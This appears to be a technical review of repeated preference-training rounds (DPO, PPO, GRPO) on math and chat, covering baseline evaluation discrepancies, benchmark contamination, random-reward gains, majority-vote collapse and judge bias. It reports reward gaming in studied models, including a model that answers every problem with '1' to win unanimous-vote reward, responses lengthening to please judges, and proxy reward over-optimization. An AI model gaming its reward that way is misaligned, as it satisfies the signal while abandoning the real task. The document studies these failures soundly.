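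*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested several models repeatedly under the same conditions. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a spread of 4.8 points, but 84.9% on MATH-500 with a spread of 0.3. These figures come from repeated tests of one finished model, and repeating the training would add further variation.

DPO after the warm-up matches PPO's average and does better on the large tests, leading by 5.0 points on MATH-500 and 7.7 on OlympiadBench. PPO leads only on AIME 2024. PPO had no warm-up, however, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO is the better algorithm. The warm-up alone raised the average to 44.4%, and PPO might have benefited from it too. The result does show that good fine-tuning data can matter as much as the choice between DPO and PPO. Xiong and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion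 using Gemma.

RAFT comes surprisingly close to DPO here, trailing by 2.6 points on average. That gap comes entirely from two problems on AIME 2024 and three on AMC, and on the three larger tests the two methods are within a point of each other. Training on wrong solutions as well as correct ones clearly helped the Gemma models over three rounds, but it shows no clear benefit in this comparison. One possible reason is that the Gemma models had already imitated half a million correct solutions, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B still had much to learn from imitation, at least about how to lay out an answer.

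### Two scores for one untrained model

Tu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.8% on MATH-500 before any training, while Zhang and colleagues report 52.4%. A 12-point difference on the same model and the same 500 problems is too large to be sampling noise, so it must come from how the teams ran the test.

The wording around the problem has a large effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested the model with and without its chat template, the fixed markers and instructions that surround a user's message in a chat system. The base model had not learned to work in that format. It scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without. Depending on which score one takes as the start, the same final result of 76.8% for iterative DPO looks like a breakthrough or a modest improvement:

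| Evaluation of the untrained model | MATH-500 | Gain to 76.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, no template | 72.2 | 4.6 |
| Tu and colleagues | 64.8 | 12.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 52.4 | 24.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, with template | 50.6 | 26.2 |

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also found that most of seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for language models reported much lower scores for their starting models than the developers' own releases or standardized tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did under a proper evaluation. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings or a more tolerant method of extracting answers would have produced the same gain without training.

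This error is especially misleading in a comparison of rounds because it affects the first round almost exclusively. A model quickly learns to put its answer where the answer check can detect it. If formatting problems lower the seed model's score, the first round's gain includes the points recovered by fixing them, and later rounds look weak by comparison.

The starting score is less of a problem in the three-round run. Its seed model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 64.2% on MATH-500, close to the 64.6% reported in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, though Wu and colleagues got 67.6% without a template. Measured from 67.6%, the first round would have gained 4.2 points instead of 7.6, not much more than the 3.2 points of the next two rounds together. The larger first-round gain is more reliable on GSM8K, because the seed model already solved 86.4% of the problems and so had evidently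 learned the format. Llama 2's starting score on GSM8K also agreed with Meta's own figure, and its first round still brought most of the gain.

A poor starting score also doesn't affect comparisons between trained models. Zhang and colleagues tested the DPO and PPO models in the same evaluation, after both had had plenty of chance to learn the format. The 4.8-point gap between them therefore doesn't depend on the 52.4% starting score, though it is less reliable because the test was small.

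### Test problems in the training text

The high score without a template may also mean that Qwen2.5 saw the test problems and their solutions during training. MATH has been on the internet since 2021, and Qwen2.5's training data included enormous amounts of web text. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models only the beginning of a problem. Given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word and then answered it correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B made up a different problem.

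The next table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the remainder exactly, in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva-Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

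Mathematical skill would not let a model complete half of a set of unfamiliar problems word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, some of which can't be solved from the part it saw. It loses this ability on tests that appeared after its release. MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 are three of the five tests in the averages above, so those averages partly measure how well a model recalls problems it has seen.

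Recall of test problems is unlikely to explain the gains on Minerva-Math, because the models could complete only one of its 272 problems. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 30.9% on this test. Removing the chat template doesn't explain this gain either, because Wu and colleagues measured only 14.7% without the template. The late improvement of Qwen2.5-7B in the three-round run was also on Minerva-Math, so recall is an unlikely cause there too.

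Minerva-Math scores, however, depend heavily on the prompts or the grading. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores 12.9% according to Wu and colleagues, 20.6% according to Tu and colleagues and 25.7% in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. A model could therefore gain several points by learning to state its answers in a form the grader accepts.

To rule out recall, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with up to 20 operations on integers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 700 problems of five or ten steps and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers were long decimals, they gave partial credit for close results. With correct rewards, accuracy rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. This model can therefore learn from correct rewards when it cannot recall the answers. However, long arithmetic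 is a narrow skill and they did not use DPO, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for the gains from preference rounds.

### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, assigning rewards at random instead of checking answers. MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Because random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards, a large gain on this model is little evidence of the quality of the training signal or the method that used it.

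Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping. Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally likely, so their effects on a token's probability should cancel on average. Clipping upsets this balance once the probability leaves the permitted band. Above the band, solutions with positive advantages stop pushing the probability up, but those with negative advantages still push it down. Below the band, the reverse happens. For a token with a probability of 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the two corrections balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore pushes such a token back up when its probability falls too far but never down when it rises, so GRPO strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

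In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of these habits is reasoning by writing Python code without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of such solutions rose from 65% to over 90%. The habit correlates with correct answers in this model. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models have no equally useful habit to strengthen, and the same training often failed to improve them.

Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours probable tokens, but they think it brings out memorized answers. On their fresh arithmetic problems, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made accuracy collapse. The chat template also matters. Adding the 21.4 points from random rewards to the 50.6% that the model scores with the template gives 72.0%, almost exactly its score without the template. By this rough estimate, which combines two studies, random rewards only recovered the accuracy lost to an unfamiliar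 format, and true rewards gained 7 or 8 points more than that.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to guide learning. Clipping does make the model more deterministic, but they find that this alone doesn't raise accuracy. They also obtained gains from random rewards with Llama models, where contamination is a much weaker explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes part of the effect to the prompt. In its experiments, models received strings of random tokens as problems and random rewards for their responses. The results of training differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before the tokens. Such an instruction can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026),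 a review of this research, considers the question unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models.

Iterative DPO has no clipping, so at least that mechanism can't operate in it. One can work out what random labels would do instead. Let z be β times the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. If a coin toss decides which solution counts as chosen, the expected loss for the pair is

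−½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z)

This is smallest at z = 0, where the model treats the two solutions exactly as the reference model does. Random labels therefore don't move the model on average. A limited number of pairs could still move it by chance, and if *Probe with Participation Trophies* is right, chance movements can be enough to raise its score. Running a few rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with shuffled labels would test this with little compute and show how many of the first round's points depend on knowing which solutions are correct.

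Until then, the evidence that answer labels drive the gains is stronger for Llama 2 and Gemma than for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The near-zero result for Llama-3.1-8B fits the suspicion that DPO on Qwen mostly brings out abilities from pretraining. But Tu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B over one round, and a weaker model may need different settings or more fine-tuning before its own solutions are worth learning from.

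## Math rounds without an answer key

Training a model with DPO on shuffled labels should leave it roughly unchanged, so each round needs some signal about which solutions are right. Two teams trained models on math problems without using known answers. One had the model vote on each answer, and the other trained it to judge its own reasoning steps.

### Votes in place of answers

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, build preference pairs with the majority answer in place of the known one. The current model writes eight solutions to a problem, and V(y) counts how many of them share the final answer of solution y. A solution with the most votes becomes the chosen one, and a solution with the fewest becomes the rejected one. The loss is

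L = w · ( L_DPO − α · log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| ), with w = ( V(y⁺) − V(y⁻) ) / 8

The part in brackets is the combined loss of Pang and colleagues. The weight w is new, and it makes a pair count more when the vote is more lopsided. The first round includes only problems where some answer gets at least half the votes.

The table shows what this does to the problem about Natalia's clips, where 72 is correct.

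| Votes for 72, 144, 24 | Chosen | Rejected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 0 | 72 | 144 | 0.75 |
| 5, 2, 1 | 72 | 24 | 0.5 |
| 2, 5, 1 | 144 | 24 | 0.5 |
| 1, 5, 2 | 144 | 72 | 0.5 |
| 3, 3, 2 | – | – | – |

In the third row, training favours one wrong answer over another, and in the fourth it pushes the model away from the right answer. With an answer check, the chosen solution would have ended in 72 in all five cases.

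A higher vote threshold gives fewer but better pairs. On MATH, a threshold of 10% gave 6,700 pairs, whose chosen solutions were correct 18 points more often than the rejected ones, and first-round accuracy was 15.4%. At 50% there were only 1,800 pairs, but the margin was 57 points and accuracy reached 17.4%. At 70% the margin rose to 68 points, but fewer than 700 pairs remained and accuracy fell to 14.8%. Removing the weight lowered first-round accuracy by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 points on MATH.

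### The same rounds with and without the key

Prasad and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3 8B and also ran Pang and colleagues' method on it using the correct answers. The table gives accuracy under greedy decoding in percent, with each round's gain in brackets.

| | GSM8K, votes | GSM8K, answer key | MATH, votes | MATH, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 41.2 | 41.2 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
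| Round 1 | 61.0 (+19.9) | 61.4 (+20.2) | 17.4 (+2.9) | 18.6 (+4.2) |
| Round 2 | 63.9 (+2.9) | 64.3 (+2.9) | 19.7 (+2.4) | 20.3 (+1.7) |
| Round 3 | 64.2 (+0.3) | – | 19.8 (+0.0) | – |

On GSM8K, the run with the answer key scored 0.4 points higher than the run without it after each round, a difference of five problems. On MATH, it led by 1.3 points after the first round, a little over two standard errors, and by 0.6 after the second. The lead on MATH also shrank with Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 3.0 points after the first round and gone after the second.

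The answer-key run's early lead on MATH probably comes from having more preference pairs. In the first round, only about 600 training problems produced a clear enough vote, while the answer check yielded pairs for 2,700. Prasad and colleagues made up part of the difference by having a language model write new problems, which voting can use because it needs no answers. The answer-key run did not have these extra problems, so the two columns differ in training problems as well as labels. A third run used correct answers for the original problems and votes for the new ones. After two rounds it reached 66.6% on GSM8K and 20.5% on MATH, which is 2.7 and 0.8 points above votes alone.

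The voting run also used some answers. Prasad and colleagues held out about 800 problems from each training set and used the answers to those problems to tune the settings and pick the best checkpoint in every round.

As with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, much of the first round's gain may come from learning how to format a solution, which a model can learn from its own majority answers even when some of them are wrong. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.1% on GSM8K and 15.7% on MATH in these tests, without worked examples in the prompt. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) lists 56.7% and 20.3% for the same model with a few examples. Those scores are 13.6 and 4.6 points higher, while the first voting round added 18.5 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on MATH.

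Majority-vote accuracy over eight samples at test time stopped improving after the first round. It went from 71.5% to 71.1% and 70.8% on GSM8K, and from 25.7% to 24.6% and 24.7% on MATH. The second round did make the greedy answer agree with the vote more often. Voted accuracy also stayed flat between the two rounds when training used the answer key, so wrong labels can't be the only reason it stopped improving.

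A longer run had similar results. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* first trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions and answers from GPT-4o, then ran five rounds on the model's own majority answers, with new problems each time. Over those five rounds, MATH accuracy rose from 55.0% to 55.9%, 56.6%, 57.0%, 57.4% and 57.8%. Each gain is within about one standard error, but the total gain of 2.8 points is about four standard errors. Mathstral-7B, which trained on the same problems in every round, peaked at 68.6% in the second round and slipped to 68.2% in the third. Neither model had a parallel run with correct answers.

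### A model that judges its own steps

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with the model's own judgment, using Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution, compares them in pairs and counts each candidate's wins. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step, and the model pairs it with the candidate with the fewest wins to form a preference pair. If all six tie, the model discards the previous step and tries again from there. DPO then trains the model on these pairs of steps instead of on whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues chose to compare steps because judges are better at this than at scoring whole solutions. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.88 when it compared single steps and 0.32 when it scored whole solutions.

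The judge starts with substantial outside help. Before the first round, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 29,000 solutions that OpenAI's o1 had divided into steps, and on about 4,200 comparisons of steps. A process reward model trained on human labels selected the comparisons, and o1 confirmed them. The preference rounds added no further labels.

The averages below cover six tests: GSM8K, MATH, Gaokao, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC.

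| | 7B, MATH | 7B, average | 72B, MATH | 72B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.7 | 36.1 | 69.7 | 48.6 |
| After SFT | 69.5 (+17.8) | 51.3 (+15.2) | 75.6 (+5.9) | 55.9 (+7.3) |
| Round 1 | 69.7 (+0.2) | 53.8 (+2.5) | 76.4 (+0.8) | 59.4 (+3.5) |
| Round 2 | 72.2 (+2.5) | 54.2 (+0.4) | 76.4 (0.0) | 59.3 (−0.1) |
| Round 3 | 73.3 (+1.1) | 55.7 (+1.5) | 76.6 (+0.2) | 60.6 (+1.3) |

On GSM8K, the three rounds raised the smaller model's score from 88.5% to 88.8% and the 72B model's from 92.6% to 93.7%. The averages look better mainly because of the two smallest tests. The 72B model's average rose by 4.7 points, and 3.8 of those points came from solving three more problems on AIME and five more on AMC. It gained an average of 1.3 points on the other four tests.

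The most reliable result is the 7B model's gain of 3.8 points on MATH, about six standard errors. Unusually, most of the gain came in the second round. Zhang and colleagues used 400 questions in the first round, 800 in the second and 1,200 in the third, so the later rounds had more data as well as a better model. Judging whole solutions, as in chat training, raised the 7B model's MATH score by only 1.2 points over three rounds and lowered the 72B model's by 0.3.

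The judge itself did not improve. On 500 test comparisons, the 7B model was right 92.8% of the time before the first round and 92.2% after the last, and the 72B model scored 95.6% both times. The largest change between scores was six comparisons, though Zhang and colleagues interpret the intermediate scores as a dip and a recovery. Over the same rounds, the 72B model's solutions to MATH problems went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, and the average step became more than 50% longer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge's own preferences, which may be unrelated to correctness.

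### From majority answer to only answer

Reinforcement learning shows the effects of prolonged training better, because it can take a new vote after every step. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B whenever a solution matched the most common of 32 answers. When the model trained on MATH problems, its accuracy on held-out contests rose about as much as with a reward based on correct answers. When it trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose equally fast at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with correct answers kept improving. At 16 problems per step, the peak came about halfway through the first pass. Accuracy also collapsed in training on MATH, but only after more than two passes.

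After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with 1, along with a few unrelated words. This earned a perfect reward because all 32 answers agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder form of this failure, in which the reasoning stays largely orderly and only the boxed answer is wrong.

A single problem shows how agreement grows without accuracy. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the ideal result of one update. If the majority answer has probability p, the update changes it to

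p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

Suppose the model gives 144 half of the time, 72 in 30% of cases and 24 in the rest. With β = 1, the probabilities in percent develop as follows:

| | 144, votes | 72, votes | 72, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Update 1 | 73 | 16 | 54 |
| Update 2 | 88 | 7 | 76 |
| Update 3 | 95 | 3 | 90 |

As long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1, whether it is right or wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the extreme case. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on AIME 2025, where its majority answers were almost all wrong. Agreement among its samples rose toward 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

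He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base by tuning the training settings. Nearly every setting still led to decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The starting model matters a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B failed within 40 steps, though fine-tuning it beforehand delayed the failure. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) likewise got a small Llama model to learn from self-generated rewards only after fine-tuning it on explicit reasoning.

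### Why collapse takes many problems

The calculation for one problem doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. The size of the training set may be part of the reason. He et al. found that training stayed stable for 600 steps with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while the labels got worse. When they trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, scores on other contest problems still improved.

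Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which each problem has a parameter of its own and all problems share one more. The shared parameter stands for anything that moves every answer the same way, such as a fondness for a particular number. With N problems, each private parameter gets only 1/N of the training, so a larger set leaves individual problems undecided for longer. The shared parameter collects the signal from all problems at once, and while they are undecided, any small bias in it grows. Collapse sets in above roughly

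N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

problems, where δ is the size of the initial bias, λ is the strength of the sharing, and G is smaller for a model that starts out more confident. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The formula's numerical predictions for that network were poor, however, and underestimated the danger.

Keeping each vote fixed for a whole round may protect preference training from collapse, as may Prasad and colleagues' threshold, which drops the problems with the most divided votes. Shafayat and colleagues tested similar measures in reinforcement learning. Using labels from the untrained model made training stable at about the same accuracy, and training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes. The five voting rounds with Llama 3.1 showed no decline either, but five may be too few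 to tell.

### What the key adds early and late

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems in the same order, once with correct answers and once with majority answers. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 26.2 points with the answer key and 23.7 without it. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with the key, but only to 77.2% without it. Most of the early gain in single-sample accuracy therefore comes from giving the majority answer more reliably, which hardly requires a key, while correct answers matter much more for changing the majority answer.

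Wrong votes do little harm at first because they push the model in unrelated directions. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. The rest comes from other labels, and the errors largely cancel across a batch. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, flipping 20% of the correct labels at random left the direction of the expected update unchanged. Flipping the same share according to solution length reduced its cosine with the correct update to 0.29. A judge that favors long steps makes errors of this second kind, though the one learned reward model in the test did much less harm, with a cosine of 0.98.

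The errors do not cancel completely over time. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive training steps pointed very slightly in the same direction, so they built up a little faster than random errors would. They followed only one model, and for only 20 steps.

Later in training, the answer key helps most on problems where the majority answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of such problems rises sharply with difficulty, so they make up more of what remains once a model has mastered the easy problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), supplying correct answers for some of these problems substantially eased the collapse. However, the experimenters used the answer key to find them, and without it a confident wrong majority can't be distinguished from a confident right one.

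## Math rounds and chat rounds compared

Most requests to a chat model have no known correct answer to check against, so chat training needs a learned judge from the start. Researchers ran repeated preference rounds on chat before mathematics. The two kinds of training level off in different ways.

Chat tests usually report a win rate instead of an accuracy. In AlpacaEval 2, a model answers 805 everyday prompts, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, so 50% means that this particular judge prefers the model's answers as often as GPT-4 Turbo's. Accuracy involves no opponent, so a plateau at a 40% win rate can't be ranked against a plateau at 82% accuracy. Only the shapes of the two curves and the ways training fails can be compared.

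### Two rounds of self-judged chat training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B both to answer requests and to grade answers. The GSM8K rounds described earlier used the chat version of the same model. The seed model came from SFT on 3,200 human-written conversations and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded every response three times on a five-point scale. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. (The paper counts the initial SFT as iteration 1.)

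| | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average response length | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 9.9 | 1,092 | 60.3 | 57.5 |
| Round 1 | 15.4 | 1,552 | 59.3 | 54.5 |
| Round 2 | 20.4 | 2,552 | 57.7 | 53.1 |

The two rounds raised the win rate by 5.4 and 5.1 points, so the gain did not shrink steeply after round 1 as it did for Llama 2 on GSM8K. Over the same rounds, GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.6 points, just under two standard errors by Wang's rule, and ARC-Challenge accuracy fell by 4.4 points, or three standard errors. Yuan and colleagues had expected little change or even some decline on such tests, because their prompts had little to do with the test material.

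Responses also became more than twice as long. Judges of chat responses, including GPT-4, tend to prefer longer ones, so some of the rise in win rate may come from length. Yuan and colleagues say that length may be a factor and that they did not study whether the model was exploiting its own judgments. They also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, and their judgments agreed with GPT-4's, but they may have preferred longer responses too.

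The judge seemed to improve along with the responses. Its agreement with human rankings of held-out pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. But this test uses a fixed set of responses written by people, so it can't measure how well the judge handles the increasingly long responses the model was writing.

### Holding length steady

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and adds a second level of judging. The model grades its own responses, then compares pairs of those gradings and picks the better one. DPO trains it on both the response pairs and the grading pairs. In each of four rounds, the model writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and grades each response 11 times.

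To keep responses from getting longer, the researchers changed how they built the pairs. The chosen response was the shortest of those graded close to the best, and the rejected response was the longest of those graded close to the worst. They also report a length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard is a test with 500 harder prompts, also judged by a language model.

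| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model (after SFT) | 25.5 | 25.1 | 1,943 | 24.2 |
| Round 1 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 1,949 | 25.1 |
| Round 2 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 2,001 | 27.4 |
| Round 3 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 2,064 | 27.6 |
| Round 4 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 2,003 | 29.1 |

The win rate in chat rounds rose by 14 points while answer length stayed nearly constant, so longer answers don't explain all the progress. The model improved only slightly in a few categories of AlpacaEval prompts, including mathematics.

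Response length can easily determine whether a round looks like progress. In a comparison run without the second level of judging, the raw win rate was 34.6% after three rounds. A fourth round raised it to 36.1% without length control but lowered it to 32.0% with strong length control. The length-controlled win rates of the two versions differed by only about one point.

Training the judge biased it toward high grades. When the model compared two gradings of the same response, it preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time after the first round and 98% after the second. The average grade for a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The researchers stopped training the judge after the second round.

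Other chat loops from the same year peaked sooner. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 8B model trained on the verdicts of a language-model judge had length-controlled win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% after successive rounds. The paper's own method also declined in the third round. The explanation given, that every round used the same prompts, resembles the one Pang and colleagues gave for mathematics. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a length penalty to the loss. After three rounds, the model reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% with little change in response length, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell.

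Comparing gains in percentage points is slightly unfair because a point is harder to gain near 80% than near 50%. A common correction is to use log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In log-odds, the four GSM8K rounds with Llama 2 gained 0.78, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.03, while the four rounds of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gained 0.12, 0.23, 0.12 and 0.17. The large first gain on GSM8K is therefore not an artefact of the percentage scale, and none of these chat rounds had a comparable gain. Part of the reason may be that the chat rounds started from a model that Meta had already trained extensively for chat.

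### Over-optimizing a judge that is retrained every round

GPT-4 is itself a learned judge, so its win rates can't fully reveal whether training has exploited a judge's weaknesses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, addressed this problem with a simulation. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labelers. They trained a reward model with 70 million parameters, the proxy, on the gold model's preferences, then used PPO to train a language model with 410 million parameters to score well with the proxy. Because the gold model was available throughout, they could check whether raising the proxy score also raised the gold score.

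The experiment had four rounds, each with new responses, new gold preferences and a newly trained proxy. In the first round, the gold score rose, then fell as the model moved further from its starting point, and eventually dropped below zero while the proxy score kept rising. The gap between the two scores narrowed in each later round because the new proxy had been trained on the kinds of response that the previous one had scored too highly. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small gap remained after four.

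Results depended heavily on which model each round started from. The most reliable method was to restart from the original fine-tuned model and train the proxy on the preferences from all rounds so far. When training instead continued from the latest model, as it does in nearly all the DPO experiments above, one over-optimized round was hard to undo, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with a better proxy. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, because after long training the model's outputs were no longer varied enough for it to recover.

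These models are tiny and were trained with PPO, so the number of rounds before the plateau may not carry over to larger models or other training methods. The simulation's proxy also received fresh outside preferences every round, an advantage that most chat loops lack, since a self-judging model receives none and an off-the-shelf reward model stays fixed.

### One training program with both kinds of reward

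The chat and math experiments described so far differ in models, data and methods. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced these differences by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one program and two sources of reward. For math, they used NuminaMath problems and checked answers with Math-Verify. For chat, they used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored responses with a fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B.

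They also varied the length of a round. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains on them, and the generating copy receives the latest weights after a set number of training steps. This interval is the length of a very short round. The samples are always current if the weights are copied after every step, and they all come from the seed model if the weights are never copied. The chat scores below are length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates and Arena-Hard scores, both judged by GPT-4o.

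| | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

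On mathematics, refreshing the samples added about five points on MATH-500 and three on the NuminaMath test set of 1,980 problems, both more than two standard errors. Refreshing them more often made no measurable difference. The DPO runs with refreshed samples scored within 1.7 points of each other on MATH-500 and 0.3 on NuminaMath, and GRPO did no better. A model can therefore train for 100 steps on up to 6,400 problems before it needs new samples. This also saves time, because the model can generate all the solutions for those steps in parallel.

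The rounds in earlier experiments were longer than 100 steps, but this experiment included no interval between 100 steps and never. It is still unknown whether those longer rounds perform worse than 100-step rounds.

Chat training gained even more from fresh samples than math training did, at least on AlpacaEval. The win rate rose by 7.4 points without them and by 30.8 points with a refresh after every step. Repetition may have widened this gap, because chat training ran for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, or 48 passes through the same 1,000 prompts, and without a refresh each pass reuses the same responses. The best refresh interval is unclear, since refreshing every 10 steps scored higher than every 5 on AlpacaEval but lower on Arena-Hard. An interval of 100 steps was too unstable to use.

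The chat runs also help separate the effect of newer samples from that of a newer reference model. The math runs with fresh samples updated both. The chat runs kept the seed model as the reference throughout, and fresh samples still brought most of the gain. New samples are therefore enough for chat, unlike in the Gemma math rounds with a fixed reference.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether DPO loses information by using only one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They paired every correct solution with every incorrect one and averaged the losses. Neither this change nor adding the GRPO loss made a substantial difference. With GRPO, the model scored 55.7% on MATH-500 with four solutions per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. Like changing the refresh interval, these variations mostly led to similar scores, so this model's plateau doesn't seem to depend much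 on the details of the algorithm.

The level at which chat win rates plateau depends heavily on the judge. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the same training raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 27.3% to 83.1%, a gain of 56 points instead of 31. Math accuracy has no comparable source of uncertainty, although the prompt and the answer check can shift it by several points.

### Entropy and length near the plateau

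If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. At 99% and 1%, it is only 0.06, and repeated samples will almost always be the same. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the entropy over all the tokens in the model's samples.

On mathematics, entropy fell sharply in every run with fresh samples, with both DPO and GRPO, even where average solution length was stable. It did not appear to fall in the run without a refresh, but that run's samples came from the seed model, so the measurement couldn't detect a change in the model being trained. Lanchantin and colleagues then added a reward for entropy to the loss, but none of the several weights they tried kept entropy stable throughout training.

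Chat training lost less entropy than math training. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that graded scores, which allow gradual improvement, may preserve more variety than right-or-wrong scores. The training settings could also explain the difference. The math runs used a β of 0.1 and the chat runs 0.01, and the optimizer's constants and the limit on gradient size also differed. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

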